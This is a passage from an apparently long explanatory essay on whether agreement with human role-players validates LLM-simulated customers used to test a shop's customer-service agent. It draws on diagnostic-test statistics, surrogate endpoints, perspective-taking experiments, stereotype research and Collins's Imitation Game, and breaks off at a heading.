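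*Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a statistics textbook, uses this to show that if two correlations are each within some small amount of 1, the third is within four times that amount. Two correlations of 0.98 therefore guarantee a third of at least 0.92. Dubrovskiy (2022) proves a version for unequal correlations. Provided that the sign of a correlation doesn't matter, the third falls short of 1 by at most twice the sum of the other two shortfalls.

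### Counting right and wrong answers

Suppose the simulation and the role-players each answer 100 yes/no questions about life with low vision, and the correct answer is the one most members give. The role-players are correct on 70 questions, and the simulation gives the same answer as the role-players on 90.

The simulation answers ten questions differently from the role-players. If all ten are among the 30 that the role-players got wrong, the simulation corrects ten mistakes and matches the members on 80 questions. If all ten are among the 70 that the role-players got right, it adds ten mistakes and matches the members on only 60. The simulation's accuracy is therefore between 60 and 80 per cent, and it repeats at least 20 of the role-players' 30 mistakes.

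Each of those repeated mistakes is a shared error, and it counts as a success when the shop compares S with R. Suppose S and R are each right on 70 per cent of the questions. If their errors are independent, so that a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other, both are right on 49 per cent of the questions (0.7 × 0.7) and both are wrong on 9 per cent (0.3 × 0.3), so they agree on 58 per cent. With the same accuracy, they would agree on 100 per cent if they made exactly the same mistakes, and on only 40 per cent if they were never wrong on the same question.

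Independent errors also limit how often a simulation can agree with role-players. If role-players are right 70 per cent of the time, a simulation that made no mistakes would agree with them on 70 per cent of the questions, and one that made independent mistakes would agree on fewer. A simulation that agrees with them 90 per cent of the time must therefore share some of their errors.

Recruiting more role-players doesn't remove the errors they share. Suppose each role-player's figure for an errand is the sum of three uncorrelated parts: the members' true figure, a misconception that all role-players hold, and personal noise. Suppose also that the true figure and the misconception each have a variance of 1, and the noise has a variance of 2. A single role-player then correlates with the members at 0.5. Averaging many role-players cancels the noise but not the misconception, so the correlation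 can't rise above 0.71. A simulation that gave the true figure plus the same misconception, with no noise, would correlate at 0.71 with a single role-player and at almost 1 with the average of a very large group. Its correlation with the members would be 0.71 however many role-players were recruited.

### What medicine knows about imperfect references

Doctors have the same problem when they evaluate a new diagnostic test. They usually compare it with an established test and score its sensitivity (the share of ill people it detects) and its specificity (the share of healthy people it clears). *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* explains that this works if the established test is a perfect "gold standard", which it rarely is.

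*A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* includes a constructed example that can be worked through with 1,000 patients, of whom 200 are ill. The reference test finds only 100 of the 200 but gives no false positives. The new test finds 160, so its true sensitivity is 80 per cent. If the two tests' errors are independent, the new test detects 80 of the 100 patients the reference test found, and comparing the two gives the correct sensitivity. If both tests tend to miss the same patients, with a correlation of 0.4 among the ill, the new test detects 96 of the 100 patients the reference test found and 64 of the 100 the reference test missed. Its apparent sensitivity is then 96 per cent, although it still finds only 160 of the 200 ill patients.

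Statisticians call this conditional dependence, meaning that the tests' results remain related even among people with the same true condition. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* explains that independent errors in a reference commonly make a classifier look worse than it is, while strongly related errors can make it look better. It adds that independence often cannot be assumed when the classifier and the reference rely on the same process. This seems to apply to a language model and a sighted crowdworker who both read "You are 70 years old and have low vision" and fill in the rest from general knowledge.

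An imperfect reference can also cause a test's correct results to be counted as errors. *Different latent class models were used and evaluated for assessing the accuracy* of tests for campylobacter, a common cause of food poisoning, in 623 patient samples. The traditional reference, growing the bacteria in a laboratory culture, misses some infections, so when a newer test detects one of these, the result is counted as a false alarm. Treating the culture results as the truth lowered the measured sensitivity and specificity of all the newer tests. After allowing for the culture's errors, the researchers estimated that two of the newer tests had sensitivities of 98.5 and 97.2 per cent.

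A simulation that departs from role-players may also be closer to group members. In the yes/no example, a simulation that answered all 100 questions as the members do would agree with the role-players on only 70. The shop would rank it below the simulation that agreed on 90, which can be right on 80 at most. But a low score doesn't show that a simulation is good, because one that agrees with these role-players on 70 per cent of the questions could be right on anything from 40 to 100 per cent. With more than two possible answers, a simulation can also differ from the role-players on a question they got wrong and still be wrong.

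*Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* (Sherwin, 2022) gives formulas that can correct some of the resulting errors if the reference's error rates are known. In the typhoid example, they turn the reference's 100 apparent cases into the true 200. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) compares two older corrections, which also require the reference's sensitivity and specificity. To apply these corrections to role-players, someone would have to estimate the role-players' error rates with data from members.

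When they have no trustworthy reference, statisticians can use a latent class model, which treats the true condition as hidden and estimates it from the agreement among several tests. These models usually assume that the tests' errors are independent, as Torrance-Rynard and Walter note in *Effects of dependent errors in the assessment of diagnostic test performance*. Torrance (1994) studied what happens when that assumption fails in *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests*. If two of three observers share errors, the model treats their agreement as evidence of accuracy, so it overestimates the accuracy of those two and underestimates that of the third. A researcher who applied such a model to the answers of S, R and M could therefore conclude that people with low vision are the least reliable source on having low vision. *Bayesian approaches to modeling the conditional dependence between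 multiple diagnostic tests* (2001) reports that classical methods need at least four different tests to drop the independence assumption.

Shared error isn't always large enough to matter. *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) simulated pairs of tests whose results had a common cause besides the disease. Ignoring that cause generally produced little bias, even when its effect was moderate. The strongest dependence came from a cause that was either present or absent and had a very strong effect on both tests. A stereotype that determines how both the model and the role-player answer a question could be such a cause.

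### Surrogate endpoints

Clinical trials often measure a surrogate endpoint, which is a stand-in for the outcome that matters, such as blood pressure instead of strokes. When a developer keeps adjusting a simulator until it matches role-players, agreement with the role-players is the surrogate, and resemblance to real members of the group they portray is the outcome that matters.

Medicine has an example of how this can go wrong. In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors with frequent irregular heartbeats were more likely to die, and they prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial took patients whose irregular beats had been suppressed by such drugs and gave them either a drug or a placebo. In results published in 1991, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

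Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox: a treatment improves the surrogate, a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, and yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. It can happen to simulators too. Here are two versions of a simulated customer answering the 100 yes/no questions:

| | Agrees with role-players where they are right (of 70) | Agrees with role-players where they are wrong (of 30) | Total agreement with role-players | Total agreement with members |
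|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 66 | 14 | 80 | 82 |
| New version | 63 | 27 | 90 | 66 |

The update raised agreement with role-players by 10 points and lowered agreement with members by 16. This could happen if the update made the simulated customer more stereotyped. Across many simulators, the two kinds of agreement might still rise together, because a very bad simulator also gets the easy questions wrong, which lowers both.

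In *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989), Ross Prentice required that a test of whether a treatment affects a valid surrogate also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. His central condition for this is that once researchers know a patient's surrogate value, knowing which treatment the patient received tells them nothing more about the outcome. For simulators, this means that any two versions that agree equally well with role-players must resemble the members equally well, however the developer achieved that agreement. A developer can't check this without some data from members.

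A stronger kind of association can also help. *Qualitative evaluation of associations by the transitivity of the association signs* (2014) examines when the signs of two associations determine the sign of a third. Besides measures that compare averages, it considers one that describes how two quantities depend on each other around each pair of values, which gives much more detail than a single correlation coefficient.

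### Small errors in the wrong places

The shop may care less about single answers than about a comparison, such as whether customers with low vision are less satisfied than sighted ones. Hullman and colleagues show that a simulation can be accurate on average and still get such a comparison wrong. Adapting their example, suppose a simulation rates satisfaction 0.25 points too high for sighted customers and 0.25 points too low for an equal number of customers with low vision. The errors cancel in the overall average, but the estimated gap between the groups is wrong by 0.5 points.

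In general, the error in the estimated effect of belonging to a group equals the covariance (a measure of how much two quantities vary together) between group membership and the simulation's error, divided by the variance of group membership. In this example that is 0.125 ÷ 0.25 = 0.5. High overall accuracy does not prevent this bias. Hullman and colleagues cite a computer experiment by Egami and colleagues in which a model's yes/no labels were 90 per cent accurate. Treating these labels as human labels in a regression biased the estimate by roughly 30 per cent. The regression's 95 per cent confidence intervals, which should contain the true value 95 per cent of the time, contained it only about 40 per cent of the time.

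Role-players would expose this error only if they didn't share it. If sighted crowdworkers also overestimate how unhappy customers with low vision are, their answers will seem to confirm the exaggerated gap.

Errors can also cancel out in the shop's favour. Hullman and colleagues describe work by Perkowski on experiments in which simulated people receive one of two treatments. If the simulation's error is the same under both, subtracting one result from the other removes it. A simulated customer who rates every agent one point too high could still show correctly that agent B satisfies customers better than agent A. To compare the agents, the simulation only has to match the difference between the members' ratings of A and B, not the ratings themselves.

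But a simulated customer can change with the agent it is talking to. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, give the example of a simulated 30-year-old man talking to one of two health coaches. If the coach uses technical language, the model may continue the conversation as a serious athlete would. If the coach speaks in general terms, the model may portray someone less active. The shop would then be comparing two different customers as well as two agents. Lin and colleagues test for this by asking the simulated user about traits that the agent couldn't have changed, such as race, and they found evidence of drift in several major families of models. Role-players might also change the details they invent for their characters during a chat, though their own race would stay the same.

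### When agreement is informative

Agreement with role-players is good evidence about group members if the role-players are known to resemble the members closely. If r(R,M) is 0.95 and r(S,R) is 0.9, then r(S,M) must be at least 0.72. The shop would first have to establish that r(R,M) is 0.95 for the same errands and the same measure.

Without such a figure, the shop can assume that the simulation's errors are unrelated to the role-players' errors. More exactly, it assumes that S and R have no correlation left once the members' figures are taken into account. Then

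r(S,R) = r(S,M) × r(R,M), so r(S,M) = r(S,R) ÷ r(R,M)

If the simulation correlates with the role-players at 0.48, and the role-players correlate with the members at 0.6, the simulation correlates with the members at 0.48 / 0.6 = 0.8. Under this assumption, agreement with role-players can only understate how good a simulation is. The shop could also rank several simulations correctly without knowing r(R,M), as long as it is positive, because the formula divides every simulation's score by the same number.

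Sometimes the figures show that the assumption is false. With the earlier values of 0.8 and 0.6, the formula gives a correlation of 1.33, which is impossible, so the errors must be related. In most cases, though, nobody knows r(R,M), and a high r(S,R) could come from either accuracy or shared error. Wang and colleagues found that models' answers often resemble outsiders' imitations more than in-group responses, which is a reason to doubt the assumption when identity is involved.

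The errors of role-players and simulators are more likely to be independent on some measures than on others. A crowdworker who misreads an order number and a language model that thanks the agent too often are probably making unrelated mistakes. But if both have the customer mention a magnifying glass, they may have got the idea from the same stereotype.

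## How accurately do people imagine another person's mind?

How well agreement with role-players validates a simulated user depends on r(R,M), the correlation between the role-players and the group members they portray. The shop with the kettle has no figure for this correlation, but psychologists have long measured how well people guess what someone else thinks, feels or wants. Their results give a rough idea of how accurately a sighted 30-year-old is likely to imagine being 70 with low vision.

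Perspective taking means imagining another person's thoughts without any new information from them. Perspective getting means learning those thoughts by asking that person. A role-player who receives only a written profile has to rely on perspective taking.

### Twenty-five experiments

Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018), in *Perspective Mistaking*, tested whether perspective taking makes people more accurate. They first asked 336 online workers to predict the result of one of eight tests. About 68 per cent predicted that people told to take the other person's perspective would do better than people given no such instruction, and 16 per cent predicted that they would do worse.

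In the experiments, one group read an instruction such as "putting yourself into the other person's shoes as if you were that person". The control group either had no special instruction or could use any strategy they liked. The first group's instruction is similar to what a role-player gets from a profile that begins "You are 70 years old".

In the first 15 experiments, participants judged strangers in photographs and videos. They identified emotions from faces, postures or pairs of eyes, or decided whether a smile was genuine or a speaker was lying. In most of the next nine, pairs of romantic partners or strangers who had just introduced themselves predicted each other's ratings of things like leisure activities, films, jokes, art and opinions. In the last experiment, some participants could ask the other person questions.

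Perspective takers in the first 15 experiments reported trying harder to see the other person's point of view and generally took longer to answer, but they were no more accurate. Across all 25 experiments, perspective takers scored 0.23 standard deviations below the control group on accuracy (95 per cent confidence interval 0.13 to 0.32). The average perspective taker therefore did about as well as someone at the 41st percentile of the control group.

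This small loss did not appear in every experiment. In one test of fake smiles, perspective takers judged 12.2 of 20 smiles correctly and the control group 13.7. When the researchers repeated the test, perspective takers scored 14.1 and the control group 12.4. So the experiments provide weak evidence that perspective taking reduces accuracy and no evidence that it generally helps. Erle and Funk later tested a more literal kind of perspective taking, in which people adopt another person's visual viewpoint. In the first of their three preregistered experiments, it improved emotion recognition only slightly.

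These results measure the effect of the instruction, not how much people know about each other, because the control groups were also guessing about other people. Without the instruction, romantic partners' predictions correlated with the real ratings at 0.64 and 0.68 in two experiments on activities, and at 0.48 and 0.33 in two on opinions. Strangers' predictions correlated at 0.40 for films and 0.35 for art, but only 0.16 for jokes and 0.07 for opinions. A crowdworker who has never met anyone like the customer in the profile is probably closer in accuracy to the strangers than to the partners.

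In one of the experiments, MBA students role-played either Burke, a manager who expects a promotion, or Stanley, the senior partner who doubts that Burke will get it. They read a page of background, discussed the promotion in a 20-minute performance appraisal, and then estimated how likely the other person thought the promotion was. Their estimates were poor even after this discussion. Students who had tried to see the meeting through the other person's eyes missed by an average of 25 or 28 percentage points, depending on the role, and the rest missed by 21 or 22, though chance could explain the difference.

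### Asking a partner or imagining one

For the final experiment, Eyal and colleagues recruited 104 couples who had been together for an average of ten years. One partner predicted how much the other would agree with 20 statements, such as "I have somewhat old-fashioned tastes and habits", on a seven-point scale. Some predictors first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were living it. Others spent that time asking their partner about all or half of the statements. The couples didn't use the scale in these conversations, so the predictors still had to convert the answers into ratings.

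| What the predictor did first | Correlation with the partner's real answers | Answers exactly right (of 20) | Answers they thought were right (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.50 | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 0.39 | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked about half the statements (two groups) | 0.65 and 0.66 | 7.4 and 6.4 | 14.5 and 13.5 |
| Asked about all the statements | 0.81 | 8.6 | 14.8 |

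Random guessing would give about 2.9 exact answers (20 ÷ 7), so people who had imagined their partner's day did only slightly better than chance on that measure. The fall in correlation from 0.50 to 0.39 was not quite statistically significant at the usual threshold, but the rise in average error from 1.46 to 1.71 points on the scale was.

Predictors had little idea how well they had done. Across all the groups, they thought they had 13.7 answers exactly right on average, but they had 6.2. Those who had asked about everything were hardly more confident than those who had asked about nothing. A role-player's confidence that she has portrayed the customer accurately is therefore poor evidence that she has.

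These correlations can go into the formula for r(S,M), the correlation between a simulation and the people it represents. Suppose a simulation correlates at 0.9 with a role-player whose answers correlate at 0.39 with the real person's. The simulation's correlation with the real person could then be anywhere from −0.05 to 0.75. If the role-player had asked the real person first and their answers had correlated at 0.81, the range would be 0.47 to 0.98.

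*The Benefits and Obstacles to Perspective Getting* (2021) repeated the comparison between asking and not asking with 160 pairs of friends on video calls. Predictors who had to ask their friend about the 21 statements were off by 0.86 points on average, compared with 1.35 for those who couldn't ask. The study had no group that imagined the friend's perspective, so it is evidence that asking helps but can't confirm that imagining doesn't.

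It also shows that people are reluctant to ask. Eighty predictors had five minutes alone with their friend to use however they liked. Twenty-four asked about none of the statements, and only ten asked about all of them. Telling half the predictors that asking works best did not clearly change this. People who expected to know more of the answers asked fewer questions, although their confidence was unrelated to their accuracy.

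### Less projection without more accuracy

Perspective taking reduces egocentric projection, the habit of assuming that others see things as we do. Eyal and colleagues used a puzzle in which a girl leaves her violin in a blue container and goes out, and her sister then moves it to a red one. Readers know where the violin is, so they overestimate the chance that the girl will look in the red container first. In one experiment, the control group put that chance at 39 per cent on average, and perspective takers put it at 28 per cent. Less projection automatically means more accuracy in this puzzle, because the reader knows something that the girl doesn't.

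In most situations, our own view is less clearly misleading. Suppose a woman rates a statement 5 out of 7, and her husband rates it 4. If he assumes that she agrees with him, he misses by 1. If he instead reasons that women of her age usually dislike that sort of thing, he may guess 2 and miss by 3, even though he has projected less of his own view onto her. Eyal and colleagues cite a 1987 study by Hoch in which married people would have predicted their spouses' preferences better if they had assumed those preferences matched their own.

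In their own experiments, too, projection could change with little change in accuracy. In one experiment with couples, perspective taking lowered the correlation between people's own opinions and those they attributed to their partners from 0.57 to 0.37. But the correlation between the attributed opinions and the partners' real ones barely changed, from 0.48 to 0.46. Perspective takers did get more answers exactly right, 6.0 compared with 4.9, but this advantage didn't reappear in the experiment with 104 couples. In seven experiments, the researchers also told some people to assume that the other person saw the world exactly as they did. These people projected much more than the control group but were not significantly less accurate.

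SharpBrains (2018) quotes Epley's suggestion that people who turn away from their own perspective may rely on other information, such as stereotypes, that is no more accurate. The experiments don't establish this explanation, but they tested some others, including the idea that perspective takers think too hard, and found no clear support for them.

A sighted crowdworker with the kettle profile has a similar choice. She can type what she would type herself, or draw on her ideas about old people who see badly. Her own habits may be the better guide to showing impatience with a slow agent, but they are probably a bad guide to reading a long return policy on a small screen. The instruction to be 70 doesn't help her decide when to use her own habits.

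Sympathizing with people doesn't ensure that we imagine their minds accurately either. In *Perspective-taking increases emotionality and empathy but does not reduce harmful biases* (2020), people who took the perspective of American Indians became more emotional and empathetic, but their harmful biases did not decrease. The paper argues that people who know too little about a group have to gather new information, because what they already know may be biased.

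### Strangers, friends and relatives

Predicting opinion ratings is rather artificial. William Ickes developed a method for measuring empathic accuracy, or how well someone infers another person's thoughts and feelings during a conversation. Hodges, Kezer and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Exploring Actual and Presumed Links*. Researchers film a conversation and play it back to one of the speakers, stopping several times for them to report what they were thinking or feeling at that point. Someone else watches the same recording and guesses what the speaker was thinking or feeling at each stop. Independent coders then rate each guess on a three- or four-level scale, which allows partial credit.

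In a 2011 Meet Innovators interview, *What Are The Evolutionary Reasons For Not Having 100% Empathy?*, Ickes reported average scores for inferring another person's thoughts of about 20 out of 100 for strangers in a first conversation and 30 for close friends. Married couples score about the same as friends. The baseline is about 5, so strangers learn something from a conversation, but they miss most of what the other person is thinking.

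Friends seem to infer each other's thoughts better than strangers do because they know more about each other. *Stereotypes and Empathic Accuracy* describes a 1992 study in which Stinson and Ickes found this advantage among male friends. Neither similar personalities nor a more involved conversation accounted for it. Hodges and colleagues add that empathic accuracy depends more on what a person says than on body language, and a role-player has never heard the customer say anything.

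The shop may find it hard to hire people who are good at this. Hodges and colleagues report only limited evidence that empathic accuracy is a stable ability, and few traits that reliably go with it. Asking candidates how well they understand others wouldn't help much, because *How Well Can We Assess Our Ability to Understand Others' Feelings?* (2019) found only a modest relation between how much people say they take others' perspectives and how well they recognise emotions.

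Accuracy scores can also be misleadingly high. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Empathy* explains that if two people tend to tick the middle of a scale, one will seem to understand the other even if neither has any insight. The same could happen with satisfaction surveys. A simulated customer and a role-player who both rate most conversations 4 out of 5 will agree closely, whether or not either portrays customers with low vision accurately.

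Such guesses matter much more in medicine. When patients are too ill to decide on their treatment, doctors often ask a relative, or someone the patient has chosen, to make the decision the patient would have made. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler reviewed 16 studies of 2,595 pairs of patients and representatives in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006). The patients said which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations, and their representatives predicted the answers correctly 68 per cent of the time.

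Representatives were no more accurate when the patient had chosen them or had discussed treatment with them beforehand. In the experiment with couples, by contrast, asking helped a lot, probably because the couples discussed the very statements they were about to predict, whereas a family conversation about illness may never cover a specific case such as a feeding tube after a stroke. Couples who had discussed half the statements predicted the other half no better than the control group did.

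A 68 per cent success rate doesn't require much knowledge of the individual. If 70 per cent of patients would accept a treatment, someone who predicted "yes" for everyone would be right 70 per cent of the time. In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007), the same three researchers presented preliminary evidence that a rule based on what people generally want could predict patients' choices about as well as their representatives do.

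### When stereotypes are accurate

A role-player relies mostly on general knowledge about groups, so the accuracy of that knowledge matters. Lee Jussim and colleagues have argued that many stereotypes reflect real differences between groups. Eyal and colleagues cite a 2015 review by Jussim's group for the point that relying less on a stereotype need not make a judgement more accurate.

Beliefs about age may be the most accurate stereotypes that psychologists have identified, according to Eyal and colleagues. They cite a 2012 study by Chan and colleagues, who asked people in 26 countries to describe typical adolescents, adults and old people. The pooled descriptions corresponded well to measured age differences in personality but exaggerated them, and individuals' beliefs were considerably less accurate. In an earlier experiment, perspective taking made young people rely less on stereotypes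 of the elderly when they judged an older person. Nobody compared their judgements with what the older person was really like, so relying less on stereotypes could have made them less accurate.

Stereotypes can also help people work out what someone else is thinking. In *Stereotypes and Empathic Accuracy*, participants inferred the thoughts of new mothers. Guesses that fitted the stereotype of new mothers tended to be more accurate, especially when the mother's actual thought was stereotypical.

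A stereotype can be right about the direction of a difference but badly wrong about its size. *The Parties in our Heads* (Ahler and Sood, 2017) asked 1,000 Americans what share of each political party's supporters belonged to each of four groups associated with that party.

| Group | Party | Average guess (%) | Real share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Democrats | 41.9 | 23.9 |
| Union members | Democrats | 39.3 | 10.5 |
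| Gay, lesbian or bisexual | Democrats | 31.7 | 6.3 |
| Atheist or agnostic | Democrats | 28.7 | 8.7 |
| Earning over $250,000 | Republicans | 38.2 | 2.2 |
| Evangelical | Republicans | 41.6 | 34.3 |
| Southern | Republicans | 40.4 | 35.7 |
| 65 or older | Republicans | 39.1 | 21.3 |

Across the eight groups, the average guesses correlate with the real shares at 0.64, but they are too high by an average of almost 20 percentage points. The same stereotypes can therefore look fairly accurate when judged by correlation and inaccurate when judged by the size of the errors.

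Ahler and Sood attribute the errors to people seeing a trait as typical of a group when it is much more common inside the group than outside it, even if most members lack it. Suppose 10 per cent of customers with low vision mention a magnifying glass in a chat, compared with 0.1 per cent of other customers. Customers with low vision are then a hundred times as likely to mention one, which makes it a memorable detail for a role-player to include, even though 90 per cent of them never do.

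In a separate experiment, Ahler and Sood tried two ways to make the guesses more accurate, and neither worked. They paid some participants a bonus for each estimate within five percentage points of the truth, and told others each group's real share of the American population. In the main survey, people who followed politics most closely gave the most exaggerated estimates on seven of the eight questions. Paying role-players more, or choosing ones who take an interest in the target group, may therefore do little to correct a shared misconception.

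Party supporters also misjudged their own side, though by less than their opponents did. On average, Democrats overestimated these groups' share of the Democratic Party by 214 per cent, and Republicans overestimated it by 306 per cent. The shop would therefore do better to ask people with low vision how they themselves use a chat window than what people with low vision are like.

Even a perfectly accurate stereotype is little help in predicting what an individual will do. Suppose customers with low vision send 10 messages on average before they give up, sighted customers send 6, and the standard deviation is 4 in both groups. In an equal mix of the two, the total variance is 20, of which 4 comes from the difference between the groups and 16 from differences within them. Someone who knows both averages exactly can therefore explain only 20 per cent of the variation, a correlation of 0.45.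 That person would predict 10 messages for every customer with low vision, and so could not tell which of them would give up sooner.

Averages are easier to predict because these individual differences cancel out. If the shop only wants to know how many messages a typical customer sends, role-players may therefore do well enough, as long as they don't all share a misconception.

### Going through the same situation

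People can learn how someone else reacts without asking, by putting themselves in the same situation. In *Inferring Perspective Versus Getting Perspective* (2017), Zhou, Majka and Epley had participants estimate a stranger's emotional reactions to 50 pictures. They could either watch the stranger's face or look at the pictures themselves. Participants were substantially more accurate when they saw the pictures, but they overestimated how much they had learned from the face and underestimated how similarly people react to the same thing.

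People who feel similarly about something can sometimes predict each other's reactions without asking. In the first study of *The Benefits and Obstacles to Perspective Getting*, 46 students predicted how happy a partner would be with various ways of dividing a sum of money. Only 12 asked the partner anything, and they were no more accurate than the rest. Most people like getting more money, so the students could judge reasonably well from their own feelings.

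Role-players experience part of the customer's situation too. A crowdworker who has to repeat an order number to the shop's agent three times feels the irritation herself and doesn't have to imagine it. This is a reason to trust role-players more on faults that would bother anyone than on problems that only people with low vision have.

Simulating the impairment is less reliable. Eyal and colleagues mention sighted people walking around a room blindfolded, which is a poor guide to lifelong blindness because they experience the loss of sight without having the skills that blind people develop. Xiong and colleagues' digital filter was a better guide to print size than to reading speed.

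### From guessing to acting

Most of these experiments asked people for a prediction, such as a rating on a seven-point scale, but a role-player has to produce behaviour, which is a different skill. She may know that some customers with low vision miss part of a long message, yet still answer every part because she read it all without difficulty. Or she may make typing mistakes and lose patience much as real customers do, without having predicted that they would. The correlations from these experiments therefore can't simply be substituted for r(R,M) in a test of a customer-service agent.

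Another difference is that Eyal and colleagues compared each prediction with the answers of one particular person, while a role-player given the kettle profile can behave like any of the many customers it fits. This makes her job easier than that of a husband predicting his wife's opinions. But the shop needs the role-players as a group to vary as real customers do, and people who all work from the same profile and the same general ideas may vary too little.

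Role-players also know much less about the person they are imitating. The couples had spent years together, and the people representing patients often knew them well, yet both groups made many mistakes. A crowdworker who has only a two-sentence description of a stranger may resort to acting out a stereotype. Studies of people imitating groups test this possibility more directly.

The experiments suggest letting role-players talk to members of the group they will play before they start. Asking helped the couples only with the statements they had discussed, so a general conversation about life with low vision probably wouldn't be enough. The role-players would need to ask about what the test measures, such as how customers read the agent's messages, what they do when they miss something, and when they give up. Even then, they would learn only what people say they do, and people often mispredict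 their own behaviour when they have something to lose.

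## Do people fall back on stereotypes when they imitate a group?

In some studies, people have answered questions or written text as a member of a group they don't belong to, much as the sighted crowdworker does with the kettle profile. They often exaggerate how the group differs from others, even when they know the direction of the difference. But people who have spent years among a group can sometimes imitate it well enough to fool its members.

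### Answering as a typical liberal or conservative

Graham, Nosek and Haidt (2012), in *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives*, gave a questionnaire about morality to 2,212 US residents or citizens who visited a psychology research website. Of these, 1,174 called themselves liberal, 538 moderate and 500 conservative. The questionnaire measures how much people care about harm, fairness, loyalty to their group, respect for authority, and purity, which includes disgust and spiritual concerns about the body. People rate how relevant different concerns are to deciding right and wrong and how much they agree with moral statements, both on six-point scales.

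Each part had three versions, which participants answered as themselves, as "a typical liberal" or as "a typical conservative". Each participant received four of the six questionnaires at random, so everyone did some imitating.

The imitations got the direction of every difference right. Liberals really do care more about harm and fairness, and conservatives more about loyalty, authority and purity. But the imitations made the differences too large. This table gives the gap between the average liberal and the average conservative score, combining the two parts of the questionnaire:

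| Moral concern | Real gap | Gap when liberals imitated both sides | Gap when moderates did | Gap when conservatives did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 0.56 | 1.52 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Fairness | 0.69 | 1.83 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Loyalty | 0.30 | 1.10 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Authority | 0.82 | 1.66 | 1.25 | 1.58 |
| Purity | 1.05 | 1.93 | 1.21 | 1.75 |
| Average | 0.68 | 1.60 | 0.99 | 1.07 |

Across all participants, the imitated gap averaged 1.34 points, about twice the real one. (The paper's summary gives 1.41 for the imitated gap and 0.57 for the real one, a larger exaggeration.) Some participants may have taken "typical" to mean someone who follows the party line, so Graham and colleagues also compared the imitations with the answers of people at the two ends of the political scale. The gap between those people averaged 1.00 and was smaller than the imitated gap on all ten scores.

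The ten imitated gaps correlate with the ten real ones at 0.98 if a gap counts as positive when conservatives score higher and negative when liberals do. A correlation would therefore hide the exaggeration, as it would with the guesses about party supporters that Ahler and Sood collected.

Liberals were the least accurate, mainly because they underestimated how much conservatives care about harm and fairness. Conservatives were the most accurate about those two concerns and moderates about the other three. This ranking may not hold for Americans in general, because conservatives who visit such a website may know more liberals than most conservatives do. The exaggeration is better supported, since it also appeared when Graham and colleagues compared the imitations with real answers from a nationally representative survey.

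People also exaggerated their own side. Liberals playing a typical liberal overstated how much liberals care about harm and fairness, and conservatives playing a typical conservative understated how much conservatives care about them. This is another reason for the shop to ask people with low vision to act as they normally would rather than play a typical customer with low vision.

### Writing as someone of another race

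A role-player in a chat has to write whole messages, which leaves more room to invent details than ticking boxes does. In *Surfacing Racial Stereotypes through Identity Portrayal*, Kambhatla, Stewart and Mihalcea (2022) had Black and white crowdworkers answer a set of prompts twice, once as themselves and once as someone of the other race and the same gender. Because the same person wrote both texts, a habit such as poor spelling would probably appear in both and could not explain much of the difference between them.

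The researchers then trained classifiers to distinguish real identities from portrayed ones. Some of the features that best revealed a portrayal were well-known racial stereotypes. Generalizations and stereotypes also seemed more common among white participants than Black ones.

Kambhatla and colleagues provide good evidence that people use stereotypes to portray another race, but weaker evidence about how many people do, because a stereotype can be a strong sign that someone is portraying another race even if most portrayals don't include it.

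### The Imitation Game

The best evidence that people can imitate a group well comes from the Imitation Game, a research method that the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans developed from the parlour game behind the Turing test. Its three players can't see one another. The judge belongs to the target group and makes up the questions. Another member of the group answers them truthfully, and a pretender from outside the group answers as if they belonged to it. The judge then tries to identify the pretender.

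In *Groups and Individuals*, Evans, Collins and colleagues (2019) tell the member to describe their own experiences and views rather than answer as a typical member would. This avoids the problem with liberals who play a typical liberal. The judges choose the questions because they know which of their own experiences outsiders are unlikely to have heard about.

The pretender passes if the judge can't identify them. A judge who guesses will be right about half the time, so researchers have to compare the number of correct identifications with the number expected from guessing. To test more pretenders, they can ask new people the same questions, pair each new set of answers with the original member's answers, and send the transcripts to new judges from the target group.

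In *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, Collins (2016) uses the game to test a theory about how outsiders learn to understand a group. People who can do what the group does, such as build instruments for detecting gravitational waves, have "contributory expertise". People who can talk about it as fluently as members but can't do it have "interactional expertise". According to the theory, outsiders can acquire interactional expertise by talking with members for a long time, even if they never do the work themselves.

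Collins, who had studied gravitational-wave physicists for decades without doing any of their physics, tested whether he could pass as one. A physicist sent seven non-mathematical technical questions to Collins and another physicist. Nine more physicists then read both sets of answers, knowing that one set came from Collins. Seven couldn't tell which, and the other two thought Collins was the physicist.

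Contact could also explain why some groups are better at passing as others than the reverse. In small experiments, blind people passed as sighted 86 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for sighted people passing as blind. Blind people spend their lives talking with sighted people, while most sighted people rarely talk with anyone who is blind. Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008) describes a similar experiment in which people talked about colour with someone who was colour-blind and someone who wasn't, and could not tell which was which.

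Minorities may not always understand majorities better. Collins reports that white South Africans understood Black South Africans much better than Black South Africans understood them, although researchers had argued that the opposite was true in the United States. He suggests that changing power relations may be involved but doesn't yet have an explanation.

If the theory is right, a crowdworker who has never knowingly spoken to anyone with low vision is unlikely to play the shop's customer well. Someone who has lived for years with a parent who has low vision would probably do better. A short briefing wouldn't be enough, because Collins describes becoming fluent in a group's conversation as long and hard.

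### Pretending to cross a street

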